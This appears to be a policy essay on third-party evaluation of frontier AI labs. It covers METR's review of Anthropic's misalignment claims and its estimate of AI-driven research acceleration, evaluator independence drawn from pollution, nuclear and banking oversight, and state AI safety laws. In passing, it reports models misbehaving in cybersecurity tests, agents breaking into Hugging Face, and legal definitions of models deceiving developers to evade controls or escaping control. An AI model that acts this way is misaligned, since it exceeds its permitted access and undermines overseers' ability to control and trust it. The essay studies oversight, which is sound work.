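The criticism matters even though the report's conclusion was right, because Anthropic has to make the same kind of judgement about every stronger model. A survey that can't detect a large speedup will give the same reassuring result even when there is one. METR therefore also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would reveal changes earlier.

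### The misalignment review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included a long section on misalignment, with its argument organized into eight claims. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believed.

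Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording and improved part of its methodology but kept its conclusions.

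Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether the eight claims support each other, but they can't tell whether the test results are complete. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the terms of their review before Anthropic announced closer access for outside evaluators, and they expected later reviews to work differently, as METR's other project that autumn already did.

### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data

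According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, which Anthropic then redacted for publication.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data Anthropic gave it. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and records that attributed progress to particular employees. It also shared surveys, internal documents on research AI had done on its own, and a forecast of a future model's results. The company withheld information it considered too sensitive in only a few cases, and the interviews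 excluded some sensitive topics.

Two Anthropic researchers, probably the best informed in the company about measuring its acceleration, spent a great deal of time collecting and analyzing data for METR. Their help improved the work, but it also meant that much of METR's evidence came through the company's own experts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had to accept Anthropic's scores for the models that turned out to matter most.

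### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR's main published evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI designed the original, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR looked at how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, it used the date when most employees first had access to them.

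This comparison produced the figure of 1.9 for the period since October 2025. If the earlier rate were 10 points a year, the later one would be 19. Anthropic has therefore made about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

The unreleased models were important to this result. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes that recent additions to the internal data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The newer models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. Someone with access only to public models could not have known this, and could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at the old pace.

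The 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. It accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, and METR got quite different results when it varied these.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
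| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including confidential evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

The wide range in the second row comes largely from assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. A benchmark index has no natural unit, so someone has to decide how much progress solving harder tasks represents. Recent gains look large if the hardest tasks are assumed to be much harder than the rest, and modest if they are assumed to be only slightly harder. According to Brinsa, most of the assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

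The figure of 1.4 is hard to reconcile with the main estimate. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. One is that the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress. In the example above, if the true earlier rate was 13.5 points a year instead of 10, the recent rate of 19 points would be only 1.4 times the earlier one. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, so adding the rivals' models distorts the comparison.

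METR based its figure of about two on the index, confidential evidence and its interviews, and the team was not unanimous. According to METR's text, as uncutnews.ch republished it in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the estimate might be too high because the index favors tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes lagged behind models' practical effects.

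A doubling therefore seems a reasonable central estimate, but only for well-specified tasks. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill that is harder to grade.

### Why METR thinks that AI is the main cause

METR first looked for other explanations and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted so long.

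The interviews suggested how AI could be responsible. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and with AI they now tried many more. But another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported came from informal Slack polls using emoji votes. METR treated it as very loose evidence, and had good reason to, given its own experience with such questions.

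METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus. METR's guess is plausible, but it depends on METR having considered all the serious alternatives and on how it weighed evidence it couldn't publish.

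Most of the help still came from AI assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, so it was not confident about this either.

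### Had the July models already crossed?

METR's review of the August risk report addressed a narrower question than its assessment did. The report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, and the company had concluded that they fell short of the threshold. METR judged that the risk was low but that the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These two judgments are consistent because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high.

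The dispute was partly about wording. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

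METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR has the stronger argument. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the factor had been 1.2. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. A reader who knew the private figure would have concluded that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the factor was above or below 2, while the public report suggested that it was still some way below.

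A system card that Anthropic published on September 1 had a similar weakness. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up its research was in line with current trends, and that METR's tests were consistent with the company's assessment of low risk. But a model can be in line with a trend even if the trend has become much steeper.

None of this proves that the July models had crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking they had not. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish a figure that made Anthropic's own report look evasive, since it had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's review.

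### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold since?

By October, Anthropic had newer models and METR had more evidence, so the answer could have changed. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

METR's figures don't quite establish whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, because the policy's baseline is the rate of progress without significant help from AI, not simply last year's rate. On the simplest reading of METR's estimates, Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times last year's rate. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times last year's rate, and AI raised it by a factor of about 1.6, which falls short of a doubling. If the true pace is three times last year's rate, the same calculation gives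 a factor of about 2.1, which is enough.

Anthropic's own statements changed quickly that autumn. Zinner compares three versions of a passage in the filings for its stock market listing:

- On October 26, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past. It also wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
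- On November 10, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as past the threshold.

The day before that declaration, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9. That estimate covered the newer Model 4 as well as Model 3, of which Mythos 5.2 is a variant, but he considers the two models close enough in ability that Anthropic had no basis for confidence.

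Zinner argues that the card and the filing can both be right, since the card is about a single model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. That is a fair reading, but it shows that the threshold is badly suited to a system card. The rate of progress depends on a series of models and on the people and computers that produce them, so every model in the series can be judged to fall short of the threshold even while progress doubles.

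Anthropic's declaration seems correct under the company's own rule, whichever side is right about October. The rule counts a doubling that the company expects, and METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration. But the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

In a statement carried by ETV Bharat on November 6, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking. When Zinner looked on November 12, Anthropic had disclosed the safety determination to prospective shareholders in a document about financial risk, but had not announced it in its newsroom or on its policy page.

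The pauses Anthropic announced on November 30 went beyond what its competitor clauses required. They also address METR's concern more directly than an ordinary release safeguard would, because the 14-day wait slows the use of each model to build the next. But that wait is short compared with the 11 weeks METR needed to work out how fast Anthropic was moving.

### What readers have to take on trust

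METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

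The redacted material included forecasts for future models, which would help readers judge the November declaration. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Rodriguez reports that most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure is missing too. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

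McCandlish defended this in his statement, saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging. He said it could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He called it a tradeoff that Anthropic was still weighing.

The argument is convincing for details of how Anthropic trains its models. It is weaker for figures that show only how fast the models are improving, because rivals can't work out a training method from a growth rate. Such figures might still encourage rivals to spend more, but Anthropic had already let METR announce that progress had doubled. The commercial reason also deserves some suspicion, since it would apply whether or not the redactions made anyone safer.

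METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers have to trust that the hidden evidence supports the published conclusions, and that METR weighed it sensibly, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. They also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR accurate and representative data, because nearly all of the data came from Anthropic and METR can't fully vouch for it.

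Someone else could reduce this uncertainty by reading the full report without making it public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. METR's conclusions may also depend on its assumptions, given its range of 1.1 to 2.9, and a second group of researchers with the same access could test whether they do.

### OpenAI's response to advice on gpt-oss

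OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows more clearly how a developer uses outside advice. Anyone can download the model's weights, so OpenAI could not withdraw it or add safeguards to every copy if it later proved dangerous. Before the release, the company therefore retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in its safety framework.

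OpenAI asked a small group of outside experts, including METR and SecureBio, to review this method. They received an early draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They reviewed how OpenAI tested the model and were not expected to measure its abilities themselves.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. According to OpenAI's model card, the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent. To address weak elicitation, it added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, built a new test of that skill whose answers the model could not have seen, replaced an outdated virology test, and tried better software for getting results out of the model. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High", and released gpt-oss.

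OpenAI declined half of the advice, including three urgent recommendations, and the reviewers had no power to delay the release. The count of recommendations also gives a clarified sentence in the paper the same weight as a new experiment. Publishing the count was still useful because it showed readers that the experts' involvement did not mean they fully approved.

METR (2025) reports that it directly evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year and assessed the model's risks before its November release, then published a summary. METR was also planning the company-wide assessments that it began the following year. Repeating these assessments would let reviewers check whether a developer had fixed the faults they had found before, which a review of a single release can't do.

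## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it evaluates?

Most readers can't see the evidence behind METR's reviews, so they have to trust that METR would publish bad news about a company that gives it access. An evaluator can become reluctant to do that without anyone telling it what to write. If the company pays, a harsh report may cost the evaluator its fee. An unpaid evaluator may still hope for more work, or need the company's permission to see the next model. An evaluator's staff may have friends or former colleagues at the company and come to share its view of which risks are serious. A company that chooses its own evaluator can also pick one it expects to be lenient, and that evaluator may sincerely believe what it writes.

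Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence more narrowly, as holding no equity in the evaluated company and not depending on it financially or operationally. This covers money and perhaps access, but not friendships or who chooses the evaluator. Other industries have dealt with these problems for much longer, and researchers tested a solution experimentally in one of them.

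### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

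The new system assigned auditors to factories at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

The researchers also measured the factories' pollution themselves. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with the dirtiest making most of the cuts.

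Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new rules. The old system's problem was therefore its incentives, not a shortage of honest auditors.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each mattered. Other research suggests that who pays matters by itself. The rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared its ratings with those of Moody's, which was already charging issuers. Standard & Poor's had been the stricter of the two, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after the change.

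Honest reports also need consequences. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, which gave the worst polluters a reason to care what an auditor wrote. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment there, in which randomly selected factories became more than twice as likely to be inspected. But the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, and their average pollution did not fall significantly.

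### What AI developers could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Each developer would pay into the pool, which would pay evaluators a fee that doesn't depend on what they find.

Assigning evaluators by lottery could work even with only a handful of them. If four are qualified, each has a one-in-four chance of getting a particular developer next year, whatever it wrote about that developer this year, so a lenient report wouldn't improve its chances. But all four would have to be able to do the same work. An expert on viruses can't replace an expert on the internal workings of models, and a lottery is pointless if only one organization is qualified. The developer would also have to show its secrets to people it didn't choose.

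Re-checks would be much harder for AI evaluations that rely on judgement. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again a few days later and get a comparable figure, and another evaluator could rerun an automated test if the developer kept the same version of the model. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on its assumptions, so a different figure from a second team would not have shown that METR was careless or dishonest. A fund therefore couldn't pay evaluators for accuracy on judgements like this one.

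Gujarat also had enough audits to make occasional re-checks a real threat. If inspectors re-check one report in five, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them re-checked, compared with 20 percent for an AI evaluator who writes a single misleading report. Because AI evaluators write so few reports, a scheme for AI would have to re-check nearly all of them to pose a similar threat.

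### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Developers could instead police each other through a joint program. The American chemical industry tried this after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main association launched Responsible Care, which required members to adopt its principles and codes of practice.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. After adjusting for size and type of production, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) matched similar plants inside and outside the program and estimated that membership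 raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

Members reported their own progress, no independent party had to confirm it, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply. A company could therefore benefit from the program's reputation without paying for improvements. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The commitments AI companies made in Seoul have the same weakness, since they included no penalty for a company that never published a safety framework.

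American nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect and grade its members' plants. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other operators. The title of Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. Rees credits the institute with much of the industry's improvement in the 1980s, but government regulation also became stricter in those years, and there was no comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

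The institute's members had several reasons to take its grades seriously. It didn't publish them, but it showed them to the chief executives of the other operators at an annual meeting, where a poor grade was embarrassing. Grades also affected what operators paid for insurance. If these pressures failed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together. The institute had criticized the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure had not been enough without the regulator, and because the institute's grades were secret, people who lived nearby got no warning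 from them.

AI developers would find peer inspection harder to accept than nuclear operators did. Most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so they could show each other their methods without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see a direct rival's trade secrets. Insurance might be easier to copy, if insurers were willing to cover serious AI accidents and based their premiums on evaluators' findings.

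### Do resident examiners grow lenient?

Anthropic prefers to compare evaluators to bank examiners. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. But examiners who spend years inside a bank may start to think like bankers.

In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. He found that examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised, and one person told him that this deference was visible within three weeks on the job.

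Statistical studies are more reassuring. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks that were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that were not among the largest in theirs. The banks that got more attention held safer loans, with no loss of growth or profit. The study doesn't separate examiners who work inside a bank from those who visit, so it can't show whether working inside a bank makes examiners lenient. But if close contact usually made examiners useless, the banks with the most supervision would be unlikely to look safer.

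How strict an examiner is seems to depend a great deal on who employs them. At many American banks, federal and state examiners take turns, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. They attributed the difference partly to the weight state regulators gave to the local economy, and found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

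Letting companies choose their regulator also undermines supervision. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America the following year, and Congress later abolished the office.

METR's team works as closely with Anthropic as bank examiners do with banks, but it is smaller and lacks examiners' legal powers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab, and that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He still considers the arrangement a real step, and would judge it by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

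Secrecy protects Anthropic's confidential information but makes it harder to notice if the six become too sympathetic to the company. Colleagues who work elsewhere are best able to tell whether the team's judgement has changed, and GovAI recommended having them check. But Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see this team's work.

### METR's donors and personal ties

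METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing money from developers. It takes no payment for its evaluations and tells donors that it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from individuals, philanthropic organizations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, which is enough support for METR to risk offending a developer.

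METR still needs developers for things that donors can't provide. *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied METR with access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

Evaluators can also have personal ties to the companies they evaluate. METR disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the risk of bias against the skills a project needs.

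According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rule on donations only partly addresses this, because it covers employees but not investors. But these ties don't prove bias, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports counts in its favor. Its independence would be tested more severely if it concluded that a developer should withdraw a profitable model, because it could then lose access to the next one.

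### Accenture and Goodfire

Accenture, a consulting company, has much stronger commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

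The fee may matter less to Accenture's independence than its other business involving Claude. Accenture and Anthropic had already formed a joint business group, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and build a consulting practice around it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore earns money when companies adopt Claude, so a damaging evaluation would hurt its own sales even if Anthropic never complained.

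The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, a condition Accenture clearly fails. According to NPR, neither Accenture's press release nor the developer's addressed the potential conflict. Some of the letter's signatories have an interest of their own, since they lead evaluation groups that could compete with Accenture.

ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also evaluate other developers. That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but no less dependent on the AI industry. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

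Losing Anthropic as a client would have little effect on Accenture's finances. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be well under 1 percent of its revenue. But size didn't keep the accounting firm Arthur Andersen independent of Enron, whose books it approved. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. That was also less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners who handled the account.

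Goodfire's work at OpenAI raises a different problem, because it combines evaluating models with improving them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Goodfire's plan to use its own platform to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment". An organization that helps fix a model is badly placed to judge whether the fix worked, and one that supplies the tools has a reason to conclude that its tools are useful.

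Goodfire has also taken money from OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, which joined a $50 million investment in the company in April 2025. Readers should probably treat what Goodfire publishes about OpenAI as research rather than an audit. Its findings may be valuable, particularly if it describes a method others can repeat.

### When the developer chooses

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that experts are concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. According to Mother Jones (whose parent organization has sued OpenAI), OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team. That allows it to keep out people who might leak secrets, but also people who have criticized it.

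Access can also act as a reward, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio has to write its review knowing that Anthropic will afterward consider giving it more access and greater freedom to publish.

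The shortage of qualified people makes these conflicts harder to avoid. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

Strict rules would further shrink the pool of qualified evaluators. Besides the proposed bar on working at two developers at once, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods in its protocols. Suppose 60 people were qualified to do this work, and a rule excluded half of them because they had recently worked for a developer. If five developers each needed a team of six, the remaining 30 would all be busy, and nobody would be left to replace them or recheck their work.

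Evaluators can do more with a small staff by using AI agents. The team that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion delegated much of its analysis to agents because there was so much material, but it warned that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. The companies under evaluation also make the best agents, which is another reason evaluators need their cooperation.

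### Changing who pays and who chooses

Pooled funding would remove the direct link between a company's payment and an evaluator's report. But a developer that dislikes a report can stop contributing to a voluntary pool. Bank regulators avoid this problem by charging compulsory fees. Without a law, developers could get nearly the same protection by paying several years in advance into a fund they don't control. Such a fund would make Accenture much more independent of Anthropic, though it wouldn't affect the consulting business. It wouldn't help METR much, because METR already has money and mainly needs access.

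Letting a third body assign evaluators would address the problems that money doesn't solve. If that body also set the minimum access evaluators get, a developer couldn't reward a lenient evaluator or exclude a harsh one. The precedent in finance is discouraging. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the regulator didn't create the board. Companies that have built relationships with their evaluators have little reason to give up choosing them.

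Developers would also have legitimate security objections to some evaluators. A compromise would be to copy arbitration services that send both sides a list of names and let each strike out a few. The third body could propose five vetted evaluators, let the developer reject one without giving a reason, and draw one from the other four. The developer could still avoid the evaluator it feared most, but it couldn't pick its favorite. Assigning evaluators this way seems the most valuable change to make first, because even a well-funded evaluator can't report on a company that won't let it in.

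Rotating evaluators would help keep them from becoming too familiar with the company. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, and fewer when the factory paid for the audit. But less experienced and less trained teams also found fewer violations, so replacing a whole team at once would probably make an evaluation worse. An embedded team of six could instead replace two people a year, so that each evaluator stays for three years and four people who know the company always remain.

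Evaluators could also be liable for false reports, which would give them something to lose by being lenient. But a small nonprofit couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and one that risked ruin over an honest mistake would either refuse the work or write reports too cautious to use. It would be better to make evaluators liable only for false statements they made knowingly or recklessly. A developer that gave an evaluator false data should also be liable, since the evaluator may have no way to detect it.

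Liability deters false reports only if someone is likely to discover them. Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron did, when investors had already lost their money. A second team with the same access as the first could repeat the most important part of each AI evaluation before the developer relies on the result. This would take up the time of some of the few qualified people, but it would give evaluators a reason to be careful before anything went wrong.

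## What does the law add to a voluntary commitment?

A developer can stop paying into a voluntary fund, turn away an evaluator or rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes. Legislators can limit this freedom with four legal tools: a duty to publish a safety framework, a duty to follow it, a duty to admit an outside auditor, and a government power to stop a release. Publication lets outsiders see what the developer has promised. A duty to follow the framework attaches a penalty to breaking it, and an auditor makes a breach more likely to be discovered. A power to stop a release can work even if the developer has promised very little.

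The table shows which tools the main laws contain.

| Law | Publish a framework | Follow it | Admit an outside auditor | Stop a release | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Yes, every year | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2028 (registration and whistleblower rules a year earlier) |
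| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No, but they regulate auditors | No | Auditors can lose their designation or registration | Criteria due by January 1, 2028; registry from January 1, 2029 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In summary, where needed, under the code | Under the code | Usually, under the code | Yes | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

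### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) notes. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

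California still lets developers set their own thresholds, though the framework has to describe how the company defines and assesses them. The state defines only the harm, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A developer could set its biological threshold extremely high, describe it accurately, and rarely have to do anything to comply with it.

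SB 53 sets a deadline that the voluntary commitments lacked. By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved. Google could no longer delay a model card for weeks because a release was experimental, unless it was sharing the model mainly for development or testing. But the developer doesn't have to involve outsiders, and can apparently comply by reporting that none took part.

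The law also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't request these summaries.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Most of it requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the company would probably have had to report the intrusion only if it involved deception of this kind.

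The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They protect employees who manage these risks when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to an outside evaluator. An employee who took such a concern to METR would need some other legal protection. The gap matters because OpenAI dismissed three researchers for alleged violations that included work with an evaluator.

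### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban and replaced most of the law with rules close to California's.

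The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers the same large developers and again lets them set the thresholds. It is stricter in some respects. Developers must describe their approach "in detail" and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the state can adopt regulations under it. When Hochul signed the original act, she announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

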